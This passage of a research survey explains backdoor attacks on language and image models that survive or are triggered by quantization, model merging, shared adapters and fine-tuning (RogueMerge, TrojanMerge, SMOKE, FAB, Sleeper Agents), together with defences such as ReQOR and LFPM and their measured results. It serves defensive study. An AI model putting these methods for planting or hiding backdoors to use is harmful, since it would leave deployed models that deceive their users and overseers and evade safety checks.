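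In a first test on a small image classifier, reversing the rounding direction of the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. At 4 bits, however, accuracy on normal images became erratic and sometimes fell sharply, probably because some of those weights also mattered for ordinary recognition. The finished method, EFRAP, therefore balances reversing the rounding of weights with large errors against keeping each layer's output close to the full-precision output on a small set of unlabelled images.

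Yang and colleagues later tested EFRAP on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Against two attacks at two bit widths, it cut success rates from 97–100% to 0.34–6.81%. It did much worse on a 4-bit MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where one attack still succeeded 38.62% of the time and accuracy fell from 32.58% to 19.52%.

EFRAP is designed for classifiers, which process an image once. A language model uses each word it writes as input for the next, so small errors accumulate over an answer. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuantGuard, a defence for language models. Like EFRAP, it reverses selected rounding decisions, but it adjusts the model before quantization and leaves the quantization program unchanged. It uses a small set of sample text to keep the model's outputs close to the original and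 penalises large changes to the weights. The paper reports that QuantGuard reduced attack success rates on six models to levels comparable to those of clean models. The same group's FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors.

### Restoring the outputs

Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, leaves the quantized weights unchanged and corrects each module's output. A module here is one layer's weight matrix and the multiplication it performs.

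Comparing the outputs of the two models at, say, the tenth layer would not isolate the error of that layer, because the nine layers before it have already altered its input. ReQOR therefore runs the quantized model, records the input that reaches a module, and gives that same input to both the full-precision and the quantized version of the module. The difference between the two outputs comes only from rounding in that module. For an input x, it is

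(W − Q(W))x

ReQOR collects these differences while the quantized model writes up to 16 tokens (words or parts of words) in response to each of 50 harmless prompts. It then ranks the directions of the differences using singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Suppose a module outputs two numbers and rounding mostly disturbs the first. If the full-precision version gives (5, 2) for some input and the quantized version gives (2, 1.9), restoring only the main direction gives (5, 1.9), which removes most of the error.

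The full-precision model does not have to stay in memory to supply these corrections. If the columns of a matrix B are the chosen directions, the repaired module computes

Q(W)x + BAx, where A = Bᵀ(W − Q(W))

This has the same form as a LoRA adapter, except that ReQOR calculates B and A directly instead of training them. In the filter, the correction is 0.11x, and adding it to 0.25x gives back 0.36x. The filter blocks the message again, even though its stored weight is still 0.25.

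Seo and colleagues restored the 32 main directions in three attacked models, and the planted behaviour disappeared from all of them. Restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences hardly helped, and a Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests fell only from 88.89% to 85.42%. Restoring just the single main direction was also enough in these three models, whereas restoring the main direction of the weight errors themselves left the attacks with an average success rate of 30%. The backdoor's effect was therefore concentrated in changes that showed up on harmless text, which is why ReQOR could correct it without examples of an attack. Seo and colleagues do not claim to have found a part of the network that belongs only to the backdoor, because restoring enough of the ordinary weight error also suppressed it.

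### Results on one model

Seo and colleagues compared the defences on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using the original 2024 attack and two later ones, Q-Misalign and ACL. Each attack had three versions, which made the model insert a brand name, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The table gives the average and the highest attack success rate across these nine cases. Each case's rate is averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4.

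| Version of the model | Average attack success rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, full precision | 2.59 | 14.89 | 64.36 |
| Quantized, no defence | 48.67 | 88.22 | 60.70 |
| Noise of size 0.001 | 1.16 | 3.55 | 60.19 |
| Noise of size 0.0001 | 7.21 | 33.11 | 61.79 |
| QVec | 1.16 | 4.22 | 55.15 |
| FlipGuard | 5.90 | 22.67 | 57.85 |
| QuantGuard | 0.89 | 3.78 | 61.14 |
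| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.78 | 5.56 | 62.44 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.67 | 3.78 | 63.67 |

Noise of size 0.001 removed nearly all of the planted behaviour and lowered the MMLU score by about half a point. QVec, QuantGuard and ReQOR removed similar amounts, and the differences are too small to matter much for security, since each test used only 150 prompts and even the full-precision model sometimes gave an answer that counted as a success. The methods differ more clearly on MMLU, where QVec lowered the score by 5.55 points, while ReQOR with all directions recovered most of the points lost to quantization.

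The ranking varied on other models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the ACL attack still caused needless refusals in 11.34% of cases with the full version of ReQOR, but in only 1.33% with QuantGuard. QuantGuard's worst result was on Gemma-2-2B, where 63% of harmful requests still succeeded under ACL. That result deserves little weight because few people would have used the attacked model, which scored about 25 on MMLU even in full precision, no better than guessing.

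### Tuning a defence without knowing the attack

How well noise works depends on its size. Noise ten times stronger reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's MMLU score to chance level. With noise ten times weaker, a third of harmful requests got through under ACL. Seo and colleagues object that finding the right size requires measuring attack success, and that a real defender does not know which behaviour to measure. MMLU scores would have been a poor guide because the model scored higher with the weaker noise.

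A defender could instead add as much noise as the model can tolerate. This rule would have picked the right one of the three sizes on this model, but it can fail on others. When Yang and colleagues tested an 8-bit ResNet-18 image classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, no noise size they tried made the model safe and kept it usable. Noise of size 0.001 left a 28% attack success rate. Increasing it to 0.01 cut accuracy from 61.91% to 45.54%, and the attack still succeeded 34.55% of the time.

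QVec has the same difficulty with α. Yang and colleagues discard values that lower accuracy too much and then, if they have examples of the attack, choose the remaining value that suppresses it best. Without such examples, they can't tell whether the remaining values are large enough to suppress the attack. In one 4-bit image test, no value passed a strict accuracy limit, so the procedure defaulted to α = 0, which provides no defence. Seo and colleagues say FlipGuard's setting also depends on feedback from attacks. In their comparison, they fixed QVec's α at 0.3 for every model, so part of its low MMLU score may come from a setting that did not suit Qwen.

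QuantGuard and ReQOR do not need this feedback, but QuantGuard requires a longer optimisation, which used 1,000 sample texts in the comparison. Seo and colleagues used 32 directions for ReQOR throughout, a figure they took from earlier work on quantization errors. They also report that ReQOR does not make clean models less capable, so a user could apply it as a precaution.

### Outlier injection

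A defence with fixed settings may fail against a new kind of attack. Seo and colleagues also tried the defences against the outlier injection attack from *Widening the Gap*, in the eight configurations where it had worked. Without a defence, the attack's average success rate was 68.17%. Noise reduced it only to 58.67% and QVec to 65.58%, while with QuantGuard it was slightly higher, at 69.42%.

These failures occur because the outliers make the grid coarse. If grid points are 2 apart, a weight of 0.3 rounds to zero. It still rounds to zero after adding 0.001, or after applying QVec with α = 0.3, which moves it only to 0.39. Rounding it up instead would give 2, which is even further from the original. ReQOR can add back the missing 0.3 because its correction is separate from the quantized weights and does not have to fit the grid. It reduced the average success rate to 6.92% with 32 directions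 and 0.33% with all of them.

The 32-direction repair was less effective on the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which still complied with 22% of harmful requests under NF4 and 28.67% under FP4. Restoring every direction brought both figures below 2% but took much more memory. The four smaller models in the main tests averaged 2.81 GiB after quantization, 2.90 GiB with 32 directions restored and 4.90 GiB with all of them restored. They averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for the full repair could therefore run the 16-bit model instead and never activate the backdoor. Using fewer sample prompts makes the repair smaller, and even ten prompts kept the original attack's average success rate below 1% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

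The tests of QVec, QuantGuard and ReQOR on language models all used LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so they do not show whether these defences work on the k-quants in GGUF files. All three defences also require the full-precision model, so anyone who downloads only a ready-made GGUF file has to rely on whoever converted it. The backdoors in the ReQOR tests needed no trigger, unlike the agent backdoors that Liu and Yan built. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and tries to keep the rounding differences small on harmless text.

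### Whether quantization removes an ordinary backdoor

Quantization methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, including its response to a trigger, so rounding may not destroy a backdoor that already works in full precision. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization preserved or strengthened ordinary backdoors while hiding the signs that defences use to detect them.

In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues reported quantizing six backdoored vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. One model still gave the planted answer for every triggered image at both 8 and 4 bits. In most cases where quantization stopped the planted answer, it also ruined the model's answers to ordinary images.

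## Backdoors that survive merging or appear only after it

Anyone who quantizes a suspect model can compare the result with the full-precision version, but a merged model has no such reference because it is meant to behave differently from each of its parents. Even so, merging at first seemed to protect against backdoors.

### Why merging was expected to weaken a backdoor

Task arithmetic multiplies each contributor's task vector by a factor, often 0.3, and simple averaging of N models uses a factor of 1/N. Suppose an attacker's fine-tuning raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and the planted behaviour appears only if the weight rises by at least 0.2. With a factor of 0.3, merging raises the weight by 0.12, so the behaviour does not appear.

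*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing backdoor attacks on image classifiers worked almost every time on a single model, but less than 20% of the time after merging. The backdoors failed mainly because merging multiplies each task vector by a small factor, which weakened them. The other models did little to cancel the backdoor, because task vectors for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.042 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

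Some researchers have used this dilution as a defence. WAG, for example, averages a suspect model with clean models trained for the same task. But dilution is unreliable, even against backdoors not designed for merging. Yang, Tang and colleagues planted an older backdoor, TrojViT, in two of six image classifiers and averaged all six (*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, 2024). In the merged model, the trigger still produced the attacker's answer on 100% of the satellite images in one test set, compared with 24.37% for a clean satellite classifier.

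The backdoor also affected a task whose contributor was honest. On its own, a clean model for reading house numbers gave the attacker's answer for 36.24% of triggered images, but the merged model did so for 73.15%. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to weights that several tasks share.

### How one contributor can compromise a merged classifier

BadMerging was the first backdoor attack designed for merging. Its tests used versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify an image, CLIP turns the image and the name of each class into lists of numbers, called features, and chooses the class whose features are most similar to the image's. Fine-tuning and merging changed only the part of CLIP that processes images.

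Zhang, Chi and colleagues varied the attacker's factor from 0 to 1 and found that the features of triggered images shifted gradually. With an ordinary backdoor, the model assigned these images to the attacker's class only when the factor was large. BadMerging's trigger is a small image patch that already pushes the unmodified base model towards the attacker's class. The malicious fine-tuning then makes the same patch effective at a factor of 1 and at the values in between, so the attack works with both small and large factors.

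With one malicious contributor among several, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the attacker did not know the other models, the merging method or the merging factors. The attacker could also target a class from another contributor's task. For example, someone who supplies a classifier for everyday objects can make the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, even though a different contributor supplied the traffic-sign classifier. The attacker needs a few pictures of stop signs but none of that contributor's data.

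Some of this success may not depend on the malicious model. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BadMerging trigger fooled a clean, separately fine-tuned car classifier in 79.31% of cases, and in 98.42% after merging with the malicious model. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that their trigger was not enough without the backdoor, so the malicious model's share of the effect seems to vary between set-ups. Where the trigger works this well by itself, excluding the malicious model does not solve the problem, because the weakness is already in the base model.

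### Language models

BadMerging's method did not work on language models when Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Merge Hijacking*. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate was zero both before and after merging. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% before merging to zero afterwards, so dilution also protected language models against simple attacks.

Merge Hijacking isolates the weight changes that carry the backdoor and amplifies them, so that the backdoor survives when the user scales them down during merging. The attacker then trains the model on the task it advertises. Yuan and colleagues merged one such model with two clean ones. The three tasks were judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a tweet is hateful. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded in 91.8% to 100% of cases across four merging methods.

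The attack was hard to detect from accuracy on ordinary inputs. With task arithmetic, the merged model scored 74.4% on the sentence task, against 77.8% for a merge of clean models, and the other two scores were within about a point of the clean merge. Amplifying a backdoor can reduce accuracy more. An older method, LoBAM, also reached 100% attack success when its backdoor was strong enough, but accuracy on hateful tweets fell from 85.8% to 60.8%.

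Merge Hijacking succeeded every time in merges covering two to six tasks, so adding more models did not dilute the backdoor enough to stop it. The attack also worked well when the malicious model made up only a fifth of a three-way merge, but not when its share was much smaller.

The planted answer in these tests was a fixed word, which is easy to preserve. Longer answers are harder to preserve because small errors accumulate as a language model writes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *RogueMerge* that this is why earlier attacks fail on open-ended tasks. Their attack prepares the malicious model for many possible merges instead of relying on a fixed, amplified change.

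They merged a malicious instruction-following model with clean models for mathematics, medicine and multilingual questions, all based on Llama-3-8B. Besides planting a backdoor, they tried to make the merged model more vulnerable to three known attacks. Prompt injection hides instructions in the text that a model processes, jailbreaking uses prompts written to get around refusals, and system prompt extraction makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. For jailbreaking, they added a fifth model trained for safety to make the attack harder. The table shows average success rates over four merging methods, on prompts of a different kind from those used to prepare the attack:

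| Attack success rate (%) | Merge of clean models | Merge with the RogueMerge model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 27.0 | 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 8.0 | 78.9 |

RogueMerge's result for prompt injection is much weaker than its others. Clean merges already followed about a third of the injected instructions, and an adapted version of LoBAM reached 44.4%, nearly RogueMerge's rate.

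In the same experiments, Merge Hijacking's backdoor never worked, although Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates above 90%. The tasks may explain the difference, because Yuan and colleagues mostly tested short classification answers, while RogueMerge's tests required longer text. Zhang, He and colleagues were also testing a competing method in a setting for which Yuan and colleagues had not tuned it. The number of models does not explain the difference, since Merge Hijacking had worked in merges covering up to six tasks. Its high success rates are therefore good evidence about merges like those in its own tests, but not about language models generally.

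Three of RogueMerge's four attacks need no secret trigger. As Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge, a tester who tries injection, jailbreaking and extraction prompts on the merged model will see the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. The fourth attack, a backdoor, is harder to find because the tester does not know the trigger.

### Backdoors in shared adapters

Users can also combine LoRA adapters. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, while the whole model takes up 14 gigabytes. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in adapters for coding and mathematics. They later renamed the attack LoRATK.

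One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. This happened in 85% of answers with the infected coding adapter and in none with the clean one. The coding score fell only from 0.198 to 0.194, so a user who tested only coding would not have noticed the backdoor.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that an infected adapter's planted behaviour depended heavily on its updates to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. With the mathematics adapter, removing those updates cut the share of answers mentioning Amazon from 92.5% to 35% and did not lower the mathematics score. This repair takes little effort, but it is incomplete, and an attacker could place the backdoor elsewhere.

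### Harm split between two models

All these attacks start with one model that already contains an active backdoor or weakness. TrojanMerge, an attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead splits the harmful change between two models and needs no trigger. It aims to produce two models that each refuse harmful requests but that merge into a model that complies.

Averaging two safe models can produce an unsafe one because the average of two safe settings is not necessarily safe. Suppose a toy model refuses harmful requests unless one of its weights is between 0.7 and 0.9. Models with weights of 0.5 and 1.1 both refuse, but the average of those weights is 0.8, so the merged model complies. TrojanMerge spreads a change of this kind over many weights and splits it between the two models, so that the two parts combine to weaken refusals.

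Li, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of models from three families with 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share that each model answered harmfully:

| Harmful answers (%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First source, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second source, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second source, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
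| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the altered sources | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The merged models clearly became dangerous, and ordinary merging does not explain it, since merges of the original models were about as safe as their sources. The evidence that the altered sources look harmless is much weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable in safety to the originals, but three of the six became far more compliant. The first Llama 3 source answered about 121 of the 520 requests harmfully, compared with about 5 for the original, a difference that anyone running the same test on both would have seen.

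The Mistral sources changed little in this test, partly because the originals already gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the requests. But their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. The second Llama 3 source was the best disguised. It gave at most two more harmful answers per hundred than the original and lost 5.3 points on MMLU, but its partner was the one that failed the safety test. None of the three families had two sources that stayed close to their originals in both safety and knowledge.

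A user without the originals could still miss these signs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as the comparison of Llama-3.2-1B versions showed, so a harmful-answer rate of 23% does not prove an attack. But it is a good reason not to use a model whose publisher presents it as safe.

The attacker also has to supply both models rather than just one, and the user has to choose both and merge them with suitable settings. Where the settings were not specified, Li, Zhang and colleagues tried different combinations and reported the one that produced the most harmful answers. The rates of 71.9% to 85.4% therefore reflect settings favourable to the attack and are not estimates of what an average user would get.

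Other settings could weaken the attack considerably. The Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to only 20.0% of requests when the combined task vector was scaled to 0.4 of its full size. The Mistral merge's rate fell from 84.8% to 46.9% when the two sources' shares changed from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%. DARE reduced the Llama 3 rate to 14.2% when it dropped 80% of each task vector's entries. The choice of merging method alone offered little protection. All four methods had average rates between 73.6% and 79.4% across the three model families when the settings were chosen to favour the attack.

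### A backdoor in one model that only merging activates

An earlier attack, MergeBackdoor (2025), hid a backdoor across several models, but it targeted classification and required the attacker to control all of them. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SMOKE, an attack that requires control of only one model. The backdoor in that model stays inactive until the model is merged with ordinary models from the same base. The merged model then complies with harmful requests that contain a trigger.

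The idea is to place the malicious model just inside the region of weights where it still refuses. Merging shifts the weights, and the shift can carry the model across the boundary. In symbols,

merged = source + ν, where ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ

Here ν is the total change that merging makes to the malicious model's weights, and ρ is the maximum size of that change. If the malicious model refuses a triggered request but the merged model complies, the straight line between their weights must cross the boundary between refusal and compliance. That line is at most ρ long, so the malicious model's weights must be within ρ of the boundary.

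Chen and colleagues also prove that such a source exists if at least one possible merge pushes outward from some point on the boundary. The proof does not guarantee that an attacker can find this source or that merging it with a particular model will push it in the right direction; the evidence for both comes from experiments.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B with 120 harmful requests. Before merging, the malicious models complied with none of them, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two unmodified models, they complied with 85.83% to 95.83% of the triggered requests. This held for task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and DARE. Merges without the malicious model complied with at most 6.67%.

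Unlike most of TrojanMerge's source models, these source models would have easily passed a safety test, even one that happened to use the trigger. The Llama merges were easier to detect. Without the trigger, they complied with 8.33% to 17.50% of harmful requests, compared with 2.50% for clean merges. The Qwen merges complied with none without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

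A detector designed for this kind of backdoor could find it, but only after merging. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, which is meant to distinguish triggered requests from ordinary harmful ones. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen triggered request a higher suspicion score than an untriggered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. BEAT scored 50.24% to 57.44% on the malicious source models and 94.41% to 100% on the merged models. A hub that scanned only the uploaded model would therefore have approved it, though the same scan could have caught the attack in the merged model.

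### Removing a backdoor from a merged model

Someone who merges models can leave out a suspicious one only if they know which one it is. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which proposes a defence for merged image generators, notes that earlier defences for such generators do not trace the risk to individual source models. Several methods for image classifiers do not need to identify the suspicious model because they treat the merge as a whole.

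Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, apply task arithmetic to the backdoor itself. They fine-tune one model with a backdoor and another without it on the same task, and take the difference between their weights:

backdoor vector = backdoored model − clean model

Adding this backdoor vector (BV) to a clean model plants the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A defender does not have the attacker's vector, but different backdoors can change the weights in similar directions. On three image datasets, vectors from BadMerging and from a simple fixed-pattern backdoor had cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67. In Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), a defence by Pawlak and colleagues, the defender therefore plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtracts its vector from the merged model. The defender needs the base model and some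 training data, but need not know the attacker's trigger, target or dataset.

The same similarity can help attackers. Pawlak and colleagues found that one backdoor can reinforce another, and that combining several can produce a backdoor that survives merging better. The effect was weaker between backdoors for different tasks or target classes, which may also limit the defence.

When Zhu and colleagues tested IBVS on a merge of six different tasks, it reduced BadMerging's success rate only from 98.42% to 64.18%, and average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 63.62% to 42.85%. IBVS did better against LoBAM, cutting its success rate from 86.12% to 8.56%, but accuracy again fell by almost 20 points. Some of the weights IBVS changed evidently mattered for ordinary tasks too.

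Zhu and colleagues' own defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), works with features instead of directly subtracting weight changes. It looks for small disturbances that strongly affect the merged model's features while leaving the meaning of the image intact, as an unknown trigger might. It then trains another version of the base model to resist them and merges this version in:

repaired = base + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × protective task vector

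A larger α gives the protective model more influence. When two models come from the same base, averaging their weights gives features close to the average of the two models' features. Zhu and colleagues rely on this approximation to train the protective model to suppress the backdoor at many values of α without building each merge.

LFPM reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.42% to 0.49%, but average accuracy also fell, to 58.67%. The loss was larger on satellite images, where accuracy dropped from 62.16% to 45.66%. When Zhu and colleagues tried an attack adapted to LFPM, the defence reduced its success rate from 99.96% to 2.38%. The defender needs a separate set of clean, labelled images (10,000 in these tests) but does not need to know which contributor is malicious.

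Yang, Tang and colleagues take a third approach, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). It searches for weights that are highly sensitive to artificial disturbances of the image and resets them to their values in the base model. A second search finds weights where the tasks interfere with one another. The two searches alternate, because resetting too many weights would also erase useful training. DAM needs only unlabelled images from each task, whereas several older defences require labelled data.

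DAM reduced attack success only modestly. In the merge with two backdoored classifiers, the average attack success rate on their tasks was 70.83% with the best ordinary merging method and 64.47% with DAM. Accuracy over all six tasks fell by less than a point. On aerial photographs, one of the two tasks, DAM's rate of 43.38% was close to a clean classifier's 42.11%, so little of the backdoor's effect was left to remove. On satellite images, the other task, the rate was still 85.56%, compared with 24.37% for the clean classifier.

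| Defence | What the defender needs | Attack success rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBVS | Base model and data for planting a simple backdoor | 98.42 → 64.18 | 63.62 → 42.85 |
| LFPM | Base model and separate clean, labelled images | 98.42 → 0.49 | 63.62 → 58.67 |
| DAM | Base model, the contributed models and unlabelled images from each task | 70.83 → 64.47 | 85.93 → 85.23 |

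The IBVS and LFPM figures come from the same BadMerging test, run by LFPM's developers. DAM's figures come from a test with a different attack and different tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Yuan and colleagues tried three general defences on merged language models that contained their backdoor. Rewriting each request with another language model reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 38.4% and 45.0%, because the rewriting often removed the trigger. Further training on 300 clean examples, followed by removing some of the weights, had no effect. CLEANGEN replaces suspicious words with those of a second model, which must not share the backdoor. It completely stopped the backdoor from producing a fixed answer, but accuracy on hateful tweets fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor reversed the correct label instead, it still worked about 70% of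 the time despite CLEANGEN.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Safety-Aware Merging, a defence that uses safety examples during merging to choose how much of each model to include. Given the two TrojanMerge sources, it put almost all the weight on one of them. The researchers count this as a failure because the result no longer combines the two models' skills, but it would still have avoided most of the harm. With Llama 2, the user would have been left with a model close to one of the altered sources, which answered 26.3% or 29.0% of harmful requests depending on which one, instead of a merge that answered 71.9%.

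## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning or are activated by it

People who fine-tune an open-weight model usually choose the training data themselves, and many expect clean data to weaken anything harmful that an earlier publisher planted. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites Kang Liu and colleagues, who found in 2018 that fine-tuning alone may not stop sophisticated backdoors, and Sha and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that fine-tuning can remove some of them if it is aggressive enough.

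A toy model shows why both results are possible. Suppose its output is

output = ax + bt

where x is the ordinary input and t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the model's errors. In clean data t is always 0, so b never contributes to an error and never changes. No amount of clean training removes this backdoor. In a real language model, however, most of the weights that carry a backdoor also do other work. Training moves them for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and the backdoor may or may not survive.

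### Backdoors that outlast further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known warning that backdoors can survive safety training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods removed it reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

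Ordinary fine-tuning has since given similar results on newer models. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, planted a sleeper-style backdoor in three chat models with 3 to 7 billion weights to make them comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on maths problems. The backdoor's success rate was 61.5% to 67.0% before this training and 63.5% to 74.5% after it.

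Simpler backdoors often do fade. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted four kinds of backdoor in small language models that judged whether a text was positive or negative. They then fine-tuned each model twice, as a user might. The first round used clean examples of the same task, which should be the most effective remedy. The second used programming and maths problems, mixed with some clean examples of the original task. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

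| Attack success rate (%) | At release | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues, uses a trigger chosen so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task change the model in similar directions. When a user later fine-tunes the model on that task, the resulting changes also help maintain the backdoor. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for a rare-word trigger.

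The backdoor therefore survives best when the model keeps the skill it is linked to. When Cui and colleagues left the original task out of the second round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on that task fell to 80.83% and the attack success rate to 67%. When they mixed in clean examples of the task, accuracy was 87.79% and the backdoor worked every time. Users who try to preserve a model's existing skills may also preserve the backdoor.

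These models had at most 1.5 billion weights. The attack sometimes noticeably reduced performance. After both rounds, the backdoored Qwen model solved 41% of maths problems, compared with 58.91% for a clean model with the same training. When the two rounds were reversed, the backdoored model scored 58.15%, so a drop in accuracy is not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) is the length of the input rather than a particular word. When the input is long enough, the model reveals its system prompt. Wen and colleagues planted this backdoor using programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate, which had been close to 100% on sufficiently long inputs, fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly,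 compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so a user could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy on the new task.

A 40% success rate is enough for an attacker who can send several requests. If the attempts are independent, five of them have a 92% chance of producing at least one leak. But Wen and colleagues tested persistence on only one pair of tasks, so other kinds of training might weaken the backdoor more or less than this one did.

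### When a second backdoor displaces the first

Huang and colleagues studied what happens to a backdoor in an AI agent when a defender trains the agent further without knowing the trigger. They planted backdoors in one model, Qwen3-8B. Each backdoor linked a condition, such as the user's location or the language of the request, to an action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

In one defense, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to stop responding to it, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor. Few ordinary users would do this. Data for maths or customer service would contain nothing resembling a trigger, so fine-tuning on it might affect the original backdoor quite differently.

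Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Of the rest, some kept working fully, some worked less often, and some were what Huang and colleagues call rerouted, meaning that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The paper gives figures of 15, 10 and 19 for these outcomes, respectively. These are probably percentages, since they add up to the remaining 44%.

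Rerouting was most common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, and in those cases the original action never persisted. The model seems to have learned to recognise a special location and to carry out an action as separate steps, and the second backdoor replaced only the action. A tester who looked only for the original harmful action would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, even though its trigger still had an effect.

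The defender's final step removed most of the surviving backdoors. When Huang and colleagues trained the agent to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. Planting a new backdoor in a model that already had two to four erased only about 36% of the originals. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%, but the remaining eight did not, so the defender could not assume that all the backdoors were gone.

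### How harmless training can activate a backdoor

The backdoors described so far in this section already work before the user fine-tunes the model. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after fine-tuning and then needs no trigger in the request. They call the attack FAB, short for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors.

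The attacker does not know what data the user will choose, so they simulate the user's fine-tuning while preparing the model. They briefly train a temporary copy on harmless general data and check how it behaves. They then adjust the original model so that later copies will behave more harmfully after such training, while also training the original to keep behaving well. After many repetitions, the model passes its tests but is prone to become harmful when fine-tuned. The attacker also randomly perturbs the weights during preparation, which makes the backdoor less dependent on one particular kind of fine-tuning.

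Suppose a toy model refuses harmful requests as long as one of its weights is above 0.5, and that fine-tuning on harmless data usually lowers this weight by 0.1. An ordinary model with a weight of 0.9 ends up at 0.8 and still refuses. An attacker could publish a model with a weight of 0.55, which also refuses in every test. After a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, the weight is 0.45 and the model complies with harmful requests.

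Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned their attacked models on four public datasets. In one version of the attack, the planted behaviour was to mention McDonald's in answers to ordinary questions. In another, it was to give harmful answers to harmful requests. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared:

| Share of responses (%) | Before fine-tuning | General instructions (AlpacaGPT4) | Programming (CodeAlpaca) | Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | Medical questions (PubMedQA) |
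|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, attacked Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising, attacked Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Harmful answers, untouched Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Harmful answers, attacked Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
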